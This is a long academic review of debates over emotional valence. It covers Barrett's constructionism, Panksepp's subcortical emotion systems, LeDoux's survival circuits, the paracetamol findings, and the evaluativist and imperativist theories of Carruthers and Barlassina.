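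For valence to pass this test, equal amounts of it should have equal effects, whatever produced them. If a bath and a win are equally pleasant and equally arousing, they should have the same effect on everything that depends on pleasantness, which might include how much the startle reflex weakens or how favourably the person judges something unrelated a minute later. Researchers would not have to know the mechanism first, just as people used thermometers for well over a century before physicists explained temperature as molecular motion.

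The comparison with temperature has limits, because a number can be useful for prediction without measuring one property. A consumer price index helps to predict wage demands, but it is a weighted average of prices such as rent, bread and fuel, and statisticians choose the weights. Barrett's later view, that valence is a low-detail summary of how the body is doing, makes valence sound more like this index than like temperature. Two objects at the same temperature exchange no net heat on contact, whatever they are made of, but two years with the same inflation rate can affect a family very differently, depending on whether rent or fuel went up. So if equally pleasant baths and wins had systematically different effects, after researchers had allowed for arousal and for what the person was thinking about, this would count against valence being one quantity.

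Valence also differs from temperature in how it relates to feeling. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, so we can say that the feeling misleads us. But valence is by definition how pleasant or unpleasant a state feels. If two states felt equally pleasant but differed on every other measure, it is unclear whether we should say that they had the same valence or that our sense of pleasantness had lumped two things together.

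### What became of the 2006 claim

Barrett returned to the subject of kinds in an exchange with Colombetti, who had proposed that emotional episodes are recurring patterns that organise themselves across the brain and body, with no internal program to cause them. Barrett, Gendron and Huang (2009), in *Do discrete emotions exist?*, rejected this as another natural-kind account. They argued that the varied cases of anger are grouped by the word "anger", not by any regularity in biology or behaviour. On this view, emotions are nominal kinds, which exist only because people group things under a name.

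Simple affective responses, by contrast, are "given by nature", they wrote, and people can have them from birth. This preserves much of the 2006 contrast between constructed emotions and natural affect. But they also remarked in passing that the neural states behind pleasant or unpleasant affect "may be numerous and varied". Barrett had used much the same kind of variety as evidence against a mechanism for anger. If she was right to do so, it should also count as evidence against a mechanism for pleasantness.

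Colombetti (2009), in *Reply to Barrett, Gendron & Huang*, answered that she had never used the term "natural kind". She thought Barrett and colleagues had confused whether emotion words pick out a deep essence with whether emotions are natural kinds. On Boyd's account, one can reject essences and still accept kinds, because a kind can be a cluster of properties. She left open whether her own patterns would qualify. Scarantino drew the same distinction that year, and it also applies to affect. If pleasantness involves varied neural states, it has no neural essence, but it could still be a kind in Boyd's sense if something keeps its properties together.

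By 2014 Barrett had become less committed. In Scarantino's (2014) interview, *Lisa Feldman Barrett*, she said that the search for natural kinds should either move down to the processes from which the mind builds emotions or stop. In 2009 she had listed these processes as affect, categorisation and executive control. In the interview she named systems for sensing the body, sensing the outside world, conceptualisation, attention and executive control, "and so on". She no longer listed affect by name, though she still said that newborns and other animals have the circuitry for it.

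Barrett's view changes most clearly in *Categories and Their Role in the Science of Emotion* (2017), where she says that people form most categories, including most scientific ones, by grouping things as similar for some purpose. These categories are not natural kinds that exist independently of anyone's perception. She adds that in constructionist theories no mental category is more biologically basic than any other, which is hard to reconcile with her 2006 description of affect as the most basic building block of emotional life. She now treats valence and arousal as features for describing how the nervous system moves from one state to another.

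In the same paper, Barrett draws a distinction about novelty that also bears on valence. Some theorists think that an event feels novel because the mind has a novelty detector. Others use "novel" only to describe what the experience is like, and make no claim about what produces it. Barrett prefers the second approach. If we treat "pleasant" in the same way, many experiences can be pleasant without any mechanism for pleasantness. She also stresses that different biological structures often produce the same outcome, as when different genes lead to the same trait, which she calls degeneracy.

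Barrett therefore seems to have dropped the claim that core affect is a natural kind, though she still held, at least until 2014, that the capacity for affect is inborn. Neither the 2009 reply nor the 2017 paper mentions the earlier claim about natural kinds. The change makes her more consistent, because her doubts about kinds now apply to her own building blocks as well as to the emotions her opponents posit.

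### The positions open to a constructionist

A constructionist could apply the strict standard to everything, so that neither fear nor core affect counts as a natural kind. Barrett's 2017 view comes closest to this. But she then loses the original reason for preferring core affect to emotions, which was that core affect is natural and emotions are not. She also has to explain why the startle reflex and the facial muscles vary so regularly with pleasantness if it is only a feature we use to describe experiences.

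Boyd's looser standard would make it easier to count core affect as a natural kind, since it allows a kind's members to vary. But constructionists would have to apply the same standard to their opponents' categories. Affect-program fear and Panksepp's inherited emotion systems would become serious candidates, and the variety of angry behaviour would no longer count against them. The dispute would then depend on evidence about mechanisms, where constructionists have no obvious advantage.

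Splitting core affect, as Scarantino recommends, could save positive valence as a natural kind and give researchers a reason to generalise from one pleasure to another. But core affect would then no longer be a single thing. Pleasure and displeasure would each need their own mechanism, and Russell's claim that they are opposite ends of one scale would need a new defence, since separate mechanisms could in principle both be active at once.

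The remaining option is to treat valence as a quantity and stop calling core affect a kind. This is probably the best fit with what Russell and Barrett first proposed. It also lets constructionists deny that fear is a natural kind without a double standard, because categories and quantities have to meet different tests. But they would need a good deal of experimental work to show that equally pleasant states have equal effects, whether the pleasure comes from a bath, a victory or music, using measures that do more than repeat self-reports. If the effects differ, valence is more like a price index, and constructionists would have to say what it combines and what determines the weights.

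## Panksepp's subcortical emotion systems and the variety of positive feelings

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who had studied emotion in animals' brains since about 1970, thought that evolution had given mammals several distinct good feelings, which people later grouped together as "positive affect". Constructionists instead begin with pleasantness in general and ask how the mind makes joy, pride or love out of it. *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects* (Panksepp, 2007) replied to Barrett's 2006 case against natural kinds of emotion, arguing that she had left out the strongest evidence. Only about 2 per cent of the research she cited concerned emotion in animals, and Panksepp knew of no way to find the inherited mechanisms without animal research.

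### The seven systems

Panksepp divided emotional life into three levels. Primary processes are the raw feelings and instinctive actions that an animal inherits, secondary processes come from learning, and tertiary processes are thoughts about feelings. Most adult emotions mix all three, which makes the primary processes hard to identify from people's reports. He looked for the primary processes beneath the cortex, in the regions where mammals' brains are most alike.

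For Panksepp, a primary-process emotional system is an inherited subcortical circuit that produces both an instinctive behaviour and a feeling. He listed seven and wrote their names in capitals to distinguish the brain systems from the everyday words. He held that the FEAR circuit is necessary for fearful behaviour and feeling, but does not by itself account for everything people call fear. Most of the systems run through the periaqueductal grey (PAG), a column of cells in the midbrain.

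| System | Behaviour and feeling | Main structures | Main chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploring and foraging; eager anticipation | Ventral tegmental area, lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens | Dopamine |
| RAGE | Attack; anger | Hypothalamus, PAG | Substance P |
| FEAR | Freezing and flight; fear | Amygdala, medial hypothalamus, dorsal PAG | Corticotrophin-releasing factor; benzodiazepine drugs reduce it |
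| LUST | Mating; sexual desire | Medial amygdala, preoptic area, ventromedial hypothalamus, PAG | Sex hormones, vasopressin |
| CARE | Nursing, grooming and fetching young; tenderness | Preoptic area, bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, ventral tegmental area | Oxytocin, prolactin |
| PANIC, later PANIC/GRIEF | Crying when separated; sadness | Dorsomedial thalamus, bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, dorsal PAG | Opioids, oxytocin and prolactin reduce it |
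| PLAY | Rough-and-tumble; joy | Dorsomedial thalamus, parafascicular area, ventral PAG | Opioids, dopamine, norepinephrine |

The systems overlap, and some chemicals, such as serotonin, influence all of them. Few things trigger the systems without learning. A young rat fears pain, sudden sounds and the smell of a cat, but it fears the sight of a cat only after a cat has threatened it. Panksepp thought this left constructionists plenty to explain, since learning determines what people come to fear, love and play at.

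The seven systems produce what Panksepp called emotional affects. He distinguished them from homeostatic affects, such as hunger, thirst and fatigue, which track the state of the body, and from sensory affects, such as disgust and the pleasure of a sweet taste. On this scheme, the warm bath gives a sensory pleasure, and perhaps a homeostatic one if the bather was cold, while the joy of the win probably draws on SEEKING or PLAY. Panksepp complained that Barrett had not said whether core affect was meant to underlie all three.

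Panksepp also had an evolutionary reason to expect many affects. Hunger prompts an animal to eat when it can, well before its energy reserves are dangerously low, and thirst likewise prompts it to drink. An animal that could only feel good or bad would not know whether to look for food or water. This is a good argument against the idea that raw feeling consists only of valence. But hunger and thirst could feel different and still be unpleasant in the same way.

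### Electrodes, missing cortex and laughing rats

Panksepp's main evidence came from electrical stimulation, in which a researcher passes a weak current through a thin electrode implanted at one spot in an animal's brain. The current carries no information, yet at some sites it makes the animal behave in an organised way, such as attacking, fleeing or calling as if lost. Panksepp inferred that the circuit must already contain this organisation. Researchers had evoked rage from essentially the same regions in rats, cats and primates.

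To test whether the animal also feels something, researchers let it control the current. Rats repeatedly press a lever to turn the current on at SEEKING sites, and animals work to turn it off at FEAR sites. Another test is conditioned place preference, in which the animal receives the stimulation, or a drug, in one of two compartments and later chooses freely between them. If it spends more time in that compartment, researchers infer that the stimulation or drug was rewarding. Panksepp called such choices the gold standard for detecting affect in animals.

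People can report their feelings directly. Electrodes implanted deep in patients' brains have triggered sudden sadness at one site, panic at another, and laughter with a felt smile at others. Panksepp noticed only very mild changes of mood when he had most of his own cortex stimulated with magnetic pulses through the skull. The comparison is suggestive but uneven, because magnetic pulses are much less precise than implanted electrodes.

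Panksepp and three colleagues removed the cortex of rats soon after birth and found that the rats still played almost normally as juveniles. So play does not need the cortex, at least in rats. Children born with almost no cortex also smile and laugh in ways that look joyful. The rat experiment doesn't show that the rats enjoyed playing, and the rest of the brain may reorganise after such an early loss.

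Rats at play chirp at about 50 kHz, far above the range of human hearing. Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf found that rats also make these calls when an experimenter tickles them. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, list several ways the calls resemble human laughter. Tickling some parts of the body produces more calls than tickling others, the rats quickly learn to call in response to cues, and they call less under stress. Panksepp thought the circuits behind these calls might share an evolutionary origin with those behind human joy.

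Drugs can also affect one system while having little effect on another. Benzodiazepines reduce fear but have little effect on the crying of separated young animals, whereas very low doses of opioids do the reverse. Panksepp predicted from results in guinea pigs, dogs and chickens that human sadness would go with low opioid activity in the brain. Jon-Kar Zubieta and colleagues later found this in brain scans of people. The prediction is impressive because it extended animal results to people and could easily have failed.

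### Whether the rewarding systems share one valence

Animals return to places where they have played, mated or had their SEEKING system stimulated, and a mother rat will work to get her pups back. SEEKING, LUST, CARE and PLAY are therefore all rewarding. The four may produce the same pleasant feeling, or they may have in common only that animals approach what activates them.

Panksepp doubted that all positive feelings share a single pleasantness. He wrote that the diversity of affect consists of "more than just core positive and negative affects", and he suggested that positive and negative affect may be "umbrella concepts" that people form because they need a simple way to talk about their feelings. He described SEEKING as feeling like the exhilaration of foraging and distinguished it from the opioid-based pleasures of sensation, a distinction similar to Kent Berridge's between wanting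 and liking. Stimulant drugs, which activate SEEKING, sharply reduce play in young rats and, unlike opioids, do little to relieve the distress of separated animals. People and animals can easily tell the effects of opioids from those of cocaine, and in one experiment animals could tell rewarding stimulation of the septum, a region near the front of the brain, from rewarding stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle.

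These results show that the rewards differ, but the rewards could still have pleasantness in common. People can tell honey from sugar, though both taste sweet by activating the same receptor on the tongue. Similarly, a rat might distinguish a morphine-like state from a cocaine-like one by features other than how good each feels.

Place preference tests cannot settle the matter either. A rat spends more time in a compartment where it got a drug, a mate or a playmate, and it would do so whether all four systems fed one signal of pleasantness or produced four different feelings that each made it come back. Showing that a rat can choose between play and food would not be enough. The brain must rank the two somehow to make that choice, but it might do so only when it decides, after two different feelings have arisen.

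The SEEKING system raises a further difficulty, because its activity may not always feel good. Panksepp thought that dopamine supports escape from punishment as well as the pursuit of rewards. If so, the system is active in a rat fleeing danger, and its activity is not enough to make a state pleasant, so something else must contribute when foraging feels good.

Some of Panksepp's own findings fit a shared valence better. He and his colleagues developed a questionnaire that measures how strongly each system shows in someone's personality. Scores for SEEKING, CARE and PLAY clustered together, as did those for FEAR, RAGE and PANIC. In the PAG, he placed negative emotions mostly toward the back and positive ones toward the front. He explained the clusters by cross-talk between the systems and by the prefrontal cortex, which may sort many signals from subcortical regions into two large categories.

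If the positive systems regularly excite one another and damp the negative ones, this cross-talk could be the mechanism that Boyd's account requires. Positive affect could then be a natural kind without a circuit of its own, which Panksepp may not have intended to concede. He said that nobody knew in any detail how the cross-talk works. He also left open whether general positive and negative affects exist in the brain alongside the specific ones.

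Panksepp was more confident about the seven systems. He thought they were natural kinds, by which he meant coherent and largely inherited functions of the brain, though he suggested that "practical kinds" might be a less loaded term. So on the three questions of unity, he would probably have answered that pleasures share no single inherited property and that pleasure and displeasure do not lie on one inherited scale. If pleasures do share something, it would be the concept that people apply to them.

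### The exchange with Barrett

Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues replied to Panksepp and to the psychologist Carroll Izard with *Of Mice and Men*, published in the same journal issue. Izard had defended basic emotions on other grounds. The dispute with Panksepp concerned five points.

Panksepp objected that Barrett had relied on correlations, mostly from brain scans and bodily measurements. He argued that functional MRI is poorly suited to studying strong feelings, since people must lie still and the relevant circuits are small, tangled and slow. He preferred positron emission tomography, which measures activity over minutes rather than seconds. Barrett and colleagues replied that both methods are suitable and that many of her studies were experiments, because having someone relive a sad event changes the brain, as electrical stimulation does. That is true, but reliving a sad event changes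 many things at once, while stimulating one site with an electrode can show what that site contributes.

The reply is stronger on whether stimulation gives reliable results. Barrett and colleagues cite Elliot Valenstein, who found that electrodes at what seemed to be the same site in different animals often evoked different behaviour. When he stimulated the hypothalamus, rats ate food pellets but refused the same pellets ground into a mash, which a hungry rat would eat. When he removed the pellets, they drank or gnawed wood, and they kept doing so after he returned the pellets. Eric Halgren and colleagues stimulated the temporal lobes of 36 patients 3,495 times. Only 267 of these stimulations produced any mental response, and just 35, in 8 patients, produced an emotional one. What patients felt depended more on their personalities than on where the electrode was.

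Neither set of results refutes Panksepp. He had said that the amygdala, which lies in the temporal lobe, is not a prime site for evoking feelings, so Halgren's results are not a test of the deeper sites he relied on. And if the hypothalamic current arouses a general urge to seek, as he believed, it makes sense that rats turn to whatever is at hand. But then we can infer little from their behaviour about which feeling, if any, the current produced.

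Panksepp held that someone who learns the subcortical layout of a rat's brain has a working knowledge of the human one. Barrett and colleagues replied that the older parts of the brain changed as the cortex evolved. In humans, the cortex sends dense connections directly into the brain stem, including the periaqueductal gray, so a circuit that both species inherited may work differently in each. Panksepp had also pointed out that subcortical damage harms emotional life more than damage to the same amount of cortex does. Barrett and colleagues answered that subcortical damage harms consciousness in general.

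**Whether a circuit for a behaviour is a circuit for an emotion.** Barrett and colleagues went through the systems one by one.

- For PLAY, damage to two of the proposed structures only partly reduced rough-and-tumble play. In a study that Panksepp himself co-authored, neither the dorsomedial thalamus nor the ventral PAG became more active after rats had played.
- RAGE groups together defending oneself, fighting for territory and other kinds of attack, which depend on partly separate circuits.
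- PANIC rests partly on the calls of rat pups taken from their mothers. These calls may be a by-product of the pups' efforts to stay warm.
- Neurons in the SEEKING circuit respond to bitter quinine as well as to sugar, and dopamine neurons respond to surprising rewards but not to expected ones.
- For FEAR, a freezing rat may simply be alert and trying to learn more about something uncertain.

Some of Panksepp's critics accepted that researchers had mapped the circuits for CARE and LUST well, but saw little evidence that the animals feel anything more specific than pleasure or displeasure, arousal or sleepiness.

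The objection about warmth weakens the rat evidence, but it applies less easily to guinea pigs, whose young are born with fur and keep warm much better. The point about CARE and LUST matters most for valence. Both sides rely on tests in which animals return to a place or work for a reward. Barrett and colleagues took the results to show a general pleasantness, and Panksepp took them to show several pleasures. The tests show only that the animals want to repeat the experience, which is compatible with both interpretations.

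Female rats prefer the place where they mated only if they could control the pace. The mating behaviour alone is therefore not enough to make the experience rewarding, which counts against Panksepp's claim that the feeling is an integral part of the circuit for the action. He could answer that paced mating engages the LUST system more fully, but someone would need to show that it does.

Panksepp challenged Barrett to explain why users can tell one addictive drug from another, why opioids and oxytocin relieve separation distress but stimulants do not, and why different psychiatric drugs relieve anxiety, sadness and mania. He wanted the core affect view to yield predictions as precise as his own about opioids and sadness. Barrett and colleagues did not address these findings directly, and described their model as a set of hypotheses that still needed testing. They did say, as Barrett did again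 in 2009, that many different neural states may underlie affect. That would accommodate the drug findings, but it is also close to Panksepp's view.

Panksepp, in *Cognitive Conceptualism* (2008), replied that his critics had misrepresented him. He restated his view that raw affect is one aspect of activity in the instinctive networks, and that higher brain regions draw on these networks when they form concepts of what matters. Neither side had changed its position much, and they still disagreed about how many positive feelings evolution supplied because they interpreted the same experiments differently.

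### Survival behaviour without feeling

Joseph LeDoux, whose experiments on rats helped map how the amygdala responds to threats, raised a more basic problem. From 2012 he argued that the circuits researchers find in animals are survival circuits, which detect dangers and opportunities and organise a response. Such a circuit can make a rat freeze without making it feel afraid. LeDoux renamed "fear conditioning", in which a rat learns that a tone predicts a shock, "threat conditioning". On his view, conscious fear arises when networks in the cortex represent the person as being in danger, and survival circuits contribute to the feeling but do not produce it alone.

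People sometimes respond emotionally without knowing why. In an experiment that van Heijst and colleagues describe, participants saw happy or angry faces for 30 milliseconds, followed immediately by a neutral face that kept them from consciously seeing the first. Their facial muscles still reacted differently to the two expressions. A reaction therefore doesn't require awareness of its cause, though it may still involve feeling. LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine also suggested that the difference between defensive behaviour and felt fear might explain why drugs that make animals less defensive often disappoint as treatments for human anxiety.

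Panksepp could answer that his evidence goes beyond reflexes. Animals choose to turn the current on or off, and people report feelings when surgeons stimulate similar sites. But people who can report their feelings nearly always have a working cortex, which could turn the stimulation into a feeling, and children born without a cortex cannot describe what they feel. The evidence therefore makes Panksepp's view plausible but doesn't exclude LeDoux's.

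The objection also applies to constructionists. Barrett thinks newborns and other mammals have core affect, but van Heijst and colleagues note that showing an animal feels good is as hard as showing it feels afraid. Barrett also rejects LeDoux's alternative. According to *Going Native. Emotion Science in the Twenty-First Century*, she thinks that linking a survival state to felt fear repeats the old mistake of assuming that fear has a fixed basis in the organism.

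If LeDoux is right, the unity of pleasure depends partly on the cortex. Even if PLAY and CARE are entirely separate circuits, people could feel both as good in the same way because the same cortical networks represent both. Pleasures would then share a felt property that mapping subcortical circuits would not reveal. It would also be unclear whether a tickled rat, whose cortex is much simpler, has that property.

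### Core affect in the plural

Panksepp and Russell debated the number of basic affects in *Categorical versus Dimensional Models of Affect* (2012), a book edited by the psychologist Peter Zachar and the philosopher Ralph Ellis. Each set out his position on eleven questions about affect, other researchers commented, and the two replied to the commentators and to each other. Panksepp called his main contribution "In Defense of Multiple Core Affects". "Core affect" is Russell's term, and the dispute is mostly about whether there is more than one.

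Panksepp, Russell and Barrett already knew each other's views well, as Russell and Barrett had both attended a seminar that Panksepp taught at Boston College in 2005. Panksepp never denied that ratings of pleasantness and arousal are useful, and he had used them in his own research. Several subcortical systems could in principle contribute to Russell's single dimension of pleasure, so the two positions conflict mainly over what comes first. Russell starts from core affect, while Panksepp holds that the joy of play and the tenderness of care come first and that people later notice they have something in common.

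Russell also predicted that no circuit is unique to fear. Experiments can test this disagreement with Panksepp, and the drug findings favour Panksepp because they distinguish fear from separation distress. The findings do much less to distinguish one positive feeling from another, partly because most of the work has been on distress.

### The attempt to combine the traditions

In 2023, Van Heijst and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by arguing that the competing theories mostly address different questions. They used the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism causes it, how it develops in the individual, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved. They concluded that basic emotion theories, in which they include Panksepp's, mostly concern how emotions evolved, while Barrett's theory of constructed emotion mostly concerns what causes them.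 Both sides largely agree that emotions help animals survive by guiding them to act in ways that suit their situation.

They also proposed that basic emotion theories explain emotions, while Barrett's theory explains feelings. Following Antonio Damasio, they defined an emotion as a bodily response that promotes survival and a feeling as the mind's representation of that response.

This division fits some basic emotion theorists but describes Panksepp poorly. He cared above all about feelings, and his most disputed claim is that subcortical circuits generate them. If we assign those circuits to emotion and leave feeling to Barrett, we concede the central point to her without an argument. The division also leaves valence in an odd position, because van Heijst and colleagues define core affect as a feeling that animals can have but also say that feelings can arguably be studied only in humans.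 So we cannot use their division to interpret a rat's return to the place where it played.

Barrett rejected the proposal for other reasons. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (Barrett, Atzil et al., 2025), she and 15 co-authors replied that splitting emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents her theory. They concluded that the two approaches cannot be reconciled because they rest on incompatible assumptions and need different methods of evaluation.

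Van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond right and wrong*, replied that they had never meant to decide who was right. They agreed that feelings are closely tied to emotions but maintained that an emotion can occur without a feeling. They proposed that researchers study particular components of emotion, such as a facial movement, across species and situations. For instance, drawing back the lips and the corners of the mouth seems to appease rivals in aggressive contexts across primates, including humans, whatever the animal feels. This example is a reason for caution in inferring valence from expressions, because the movement is the human smile, which many researchers use as a sign of pleasure.

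## Carruthers's case that valence is a single evaluative signal

Panksepp's experiments could not show whether rewarding states share a single kind of pleasantness. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks there is now enough evidence, much of it from studies of humans, to say that they do. In *Valence and Value* (2018), he argued that valence is a single natural kind that occurs in every pain, pleasure, emotion, mood and felt desire. If he is right, the warm bath and the win are pleasant in the same way.

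In *Beyond good and bad* (2020), the philosopher Luca Barlassina sets out Carruthers's three reasons. The first is that one brain network responds to pleasant and unpleasant things of many sorts. The second is that people can use valence to choose between options as different as a film and a meal. The third is that the same interventions, notably paracetamol, change the valence of several sorts of feeling. Barlassina agrees that valence is a natural kind but rejects Carruthers's account of what it is.

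The network consists of the anterior insula (part of a fold of cortex at the side of the brain), the striatum (a group of structures deep in the brain) and areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. It responds to food, money, sights and touch, and even to pleasures that people only imagine. This counts against the idea that each pleasure has its own brain region. But it doesn't show that pleasures share a signal, because a brain scanner averages over many thousands of neurons, and neurons with different functions can lie side by side. Some of the activity may not concern valence. Barlassina notes that one of these areas, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, is also active when people think about themselves.

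The argument from choice is more persuasive. Suppose you could go to the cinema or to a restaurant. You imagine each, notice which seems more pleasant and choose that one. Carruthers reasons that you could not do this unless the pleasures of the film and the food were amounts of the same thing. People clearly do make such choices, but the brain may rank the options only after different feelings have arisen, as it may when a rat chooses between play and food. Similarly, a shopkeeper can compare an offer in euros with one in dollars by converting one into the other, even though they are different currencies.

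### The paracetamol evidence

Paracetamol (acetaminophen) relieves headaches, and some experiments suggest that it also relieves hurt feelings. In 2010 Nathan DeWall and colleagues gave 62 healthy people either 1,000 mg a day or a placebo and asked them every day how hurt they felt. *Social pain*, a systematic review by Brooks, Cordero and colleagues (2025), reports that hurt feelings declined in the paracetamol group, with a significant effect from the ninth day, and did not change in the placebo group. The drug also reduced activity in the anterior insula and another area that researchers associate with the distress of rejection.

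Geoffrey Durso and colleagues then tested whether paracetamol dulls pleasure too. In *Over-the-Counter Relief From Pains and Pleasures Alike* (2015), they showed people pleasant and unpleasant pictures after a dose of the drug or a placebo. Those given paracetamol rated the unpleasant pictures as less unpleasant and the pleasant ones as less pleasant. The first experiment had 82 students, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Paracetamol blunts both negative and positive emotions*. A second, with 85 new participants, gave similar results, according to HCPLive's *Most Common Drug Ingredient in the US Kills Emotions*.

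Later experiments have given these findings mixed support. Brooks and colleagues found three trials of paracetamol for social pain, including DeWall's, and concluded that all three showed a benefit. The other two are less encouraging than that suggests. In one, 15 people took the drug for three weeks, and it helped only those who were unusually forgiving. Their hurt feelings fell by 18.5 per cent, while those of equally forgiving people who did not take it barely changed. This subgroup was so small that the effect could easily be due to chance.

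In the other trial, 72 students predicted whether strangers would accept or reject them, then learned the answer. The researchers measured how much each student's heart slowed at the news, along with a brain response called the P3. As the title *Acetaminophen does not affect cardiac and brain responses to social rejection* (2021) indicates, the drug changed neither. The primary outcome was the slowing of the heart after an unexpected rejection, according to what appears to be the trial's entry in the Dutch register Onderzoek met Mensen, so the researchers probably found no effect on the measure that mattered most to them.

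Brooks and colleagues counted this trial as positive because of the students' predictions. Those on placebo came to expect acceptance less often as the task went on, while those on paracetamol stayed as optimistic as before. The researchers suggested that rejection hurt the paracetamol group less, so they learned less from it. That is possible, but a drug that made people less attentive might have the same effect.

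The largest of these experiments, *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing* (Garrison, Mcdonald and colleagues, 2021), tested 173 students. It measured the late positive potential, a brain response that grows when a picture is emotional, and a second response, to feedback in a learning task. Both responses appeared as usual, and a 1,000 mg dose altered neither. This is not a direct repeat of Durso's work, which relied on ratings, but one would expect the drug to change these responses if it dulled feeling at its source. *A Social Analgesic?* found that paracetamol reduced people's empathy with others' pleasure. An hour after taking it, though, their own positive and negative feelings were no different from those of people on placebo, perhaps because they had not yet read the stories meant to move them and so had little feeling to dull.

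On the best reading of this evidence, paracetamol may slightly lower some people's ratings of their feelings. Even a large and reliable effect would not show that the feelings are of one kind, because a drug can act on several systems at once, as alcohol does on speech and balance. The drugs Panksepp cited suggest the opposite, since they relieve fear and separation distress separately. Carruthers could reply that these drugs act on what triggers the displeasure and not on the displeasure itself, but the same might be true of paracetamol.

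### A representation of value

In 2018 Carruthers compared two accounts of what valence could be if it is a single kind. On the first, it is an intrinsic quality of experience, a feel that all pleasures share. He preferred the second, evaluativism, on which a pleasant experience represents something as good and an unpleasant one represents something as bad.

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, compares valence to the sense of number. A baby can see that one group has more dots than another without counting or having any concept of number. Valence likewise varies in strength with how good or bad something is, and an animal needs no concept of goodness to have it. Goodness here means adaptive value, roughly what tended to help an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce.

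1. Natural selection has fixed the value of some things for us, such as food when we are hungry and damage to our bodies.
2. We learn the value of other things because they predict these. Someone who vomits after eating a chicken salad may be unable to bear chicken for weeks.
3. The processes that produce valence, which psychologists call appraisals, respond to both sorts of value. Valence therefore carries information about adaptive value.
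4. Choosing what seems more pleasant is useful only because valence carries this information, which explains why valence came to guide choice and learning.
5. On leading theories of mental content, a signal represents whatever it must carry information about to explain the job it does. Valence therefore represents adaptive value.

On this view, valence can misrepresent value, as when an artificial sweetener tastes good but provides almost no energy. The weak point is the step from what valence represents to what makes an experience pleasant. A smoke alarm's beep carries information about smoke, but that isn't what makes it loud. Carruthers replies that once we accept that valence represents value, we can explain its role in choice and learning without adding anything else, so anyone who wants to add something must show why.

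### A command to have more or less

Barlassina and the philosopher Max Khan Hayward defend reflexive imperativism, the theory that a pleasant experience has the content "more of me" and an unpleasant one has the content "less of me", where "me" means that type of experience. Carruthers thinks a neutral feeling of warmth in the neck becomes pleasant when it also represents the state of the neck as good, while Barlassina and Hayward think it becomes pleasant when it also includes an instruction to get more of that feeling. Such instructions can be stronger or weaker, so people could compare a film and a meal by comparing the strength of the instructions.

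The main difference is that Carruthers's valence concerns things in the world or the body, while theirs concerns the experience itself. If they are right that valence is a demand for experiences, and all decisions depend on valence, as Carruthers suspects, then people do everything to get certain experiences for themselves. Carruthers objected in 2018 that people sacrifice their lives for revolutions they will not live to enjoy. Barlassina replied that such people identify with their group and can imagine feeling pleasure through it after their own deaths. He cites studies in which fighters and religious extremists describe a sense of oneness with their group. His explanation may be true of martyrs, but it is less plausible for a dying man who leaves money to a hospital he has never visited.

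Barlassina's best arguments are cases in which an experience seems to be pleasant or unpleasant independently of how good or bad its object seems.

**The sadist and the doctor.** In *Valence*, Barlassina describes a kind doctor and a sadistic one looking at the same terrible neck injury. Both see it as bad, but the sight is unpleasant for the first and pleasant for the second. If unpleasantness were just seeing something as bad, both would find it unpleasant. Carruthers answers a similar case, in which an injury upsets a trainee but not an expert, by distinguishing a judgement that something is bad from the more primitive representation that makes up valence. The expert judges the injury to be bad but no longer finds it disgusting. Similarly, the sadist can know that the injury is bad for the patient while his appraisal of it is positive.

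This reply works, but it makes evaluativism harder to test. If we can tell how someone primitively represents an injury only from how the sight feels, no case of this sort could count against the theory. Carruthers therefore needs evidence from what people choose and learn, which the command theory can usually explain too.

You eat a hot pepper and your mouth burns, so you drink milk, although you know that your mouth is not damaged. Barlassina argues that if the unpleasantness represented bad damage in your mouth, knowing that the representation was false should have stopped you from acting on it. Carruthers (2023) doesn't discuss this case. He could reply that primitive representations don't change with our beliefs, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after we have measured them. That would explain why the burning stays unpleasant, but not why you drink the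 milk, since people who have measured the lines stop acting as if one were longer.

A better reply of his is that people can appraise their own experiences as well as the world. The burning sensation may itself seem bad, whether or not there is damage, and you drink the milk to get rid of it. He replies the same way elsewhere to Barlassina's example of a saint who is proud of saving a village but finds her pride unpleasant because a servant of God should be humble. This reply lets evaluativism explain the pepper case, but it also means that much ordinary displeasure is about experiences, as Barlassina and Hayward say.

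Someone can wake up miserable without knowing why, when nothing in his life seems bad to him. Barlassina concludes that his misery evaluates nothing and is simply an urge for that very misery to stop. Carruthers replies that such moods are about the world in general. A depressed person looks at a blue sky or a bank of azaleas and feels nothing, and then the absence of the usual joy seems bad, and so does the person's own listless body. This is plausible for depression, but it's not obvious that every bad mood is about such things. Introspection probably can't settle the matter, since anyone awake has a body and surroundings that the mood could be about.

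Barlassina and Hayward also appealed to a man whose stroke had left him unable to feel pain sensations in his left arm. When researchers stimulated his left hand with a laser, he reported an unpleasant feeling that he could not describe further. Barlassina and Hayward took this to be pure valence, with no object. Carruthers points out that their quotation from the case report leaves out a phrase in which the man placed the feeling "somewhere between fingertip and shoulder". He therefore felt something bad in a region of his body, though a vague one.

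Carruthers also objects to the command theory because he expects commands to depend on the brain areas that plan actions or keep goals in mind, and researchers find valence signals mostly elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because an instruction as general as "less of me" need not be stored where the brain plans movements. He also notes that people can't help looking at a gruesome accident, whereas a command to have less of that experience should make them look away. Barlassina could reply that curiosity outweighs the command, but Carruthers can explain the looking by valence alone, since bad things are worth knowing about. Barlassina also admits that he doesn't know why evolution would have added commands about experiences to the many urges that already direct us to act on the world. Evaluativists can answer that question, and on balance their theory is better supported, though it must allow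 that we often evaluate experiences too.

### Two networks and one scale

Much of Carruthers's 2018 case concerned one network and one currency for both good and bad. In 2023 he writes that the networks for positive and negative valence are "largely distinct". He places positive valence mainly in connections between the lower part of the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just behind the eyes. He says negative valence depends mostly on the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. So the insula and striatum, which he treated in 2018 as parts of one network, belong mainly to different networks in his 2023 account.

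Carruthers concludes that positive and negative valence are two types of representation that share a scale, rather than a single dimension with a neutral midpoint. A company's assets and debts are similar. Accountants record them separately, and both can be large at once, but one can be subtracted from the other because both are in dollars.

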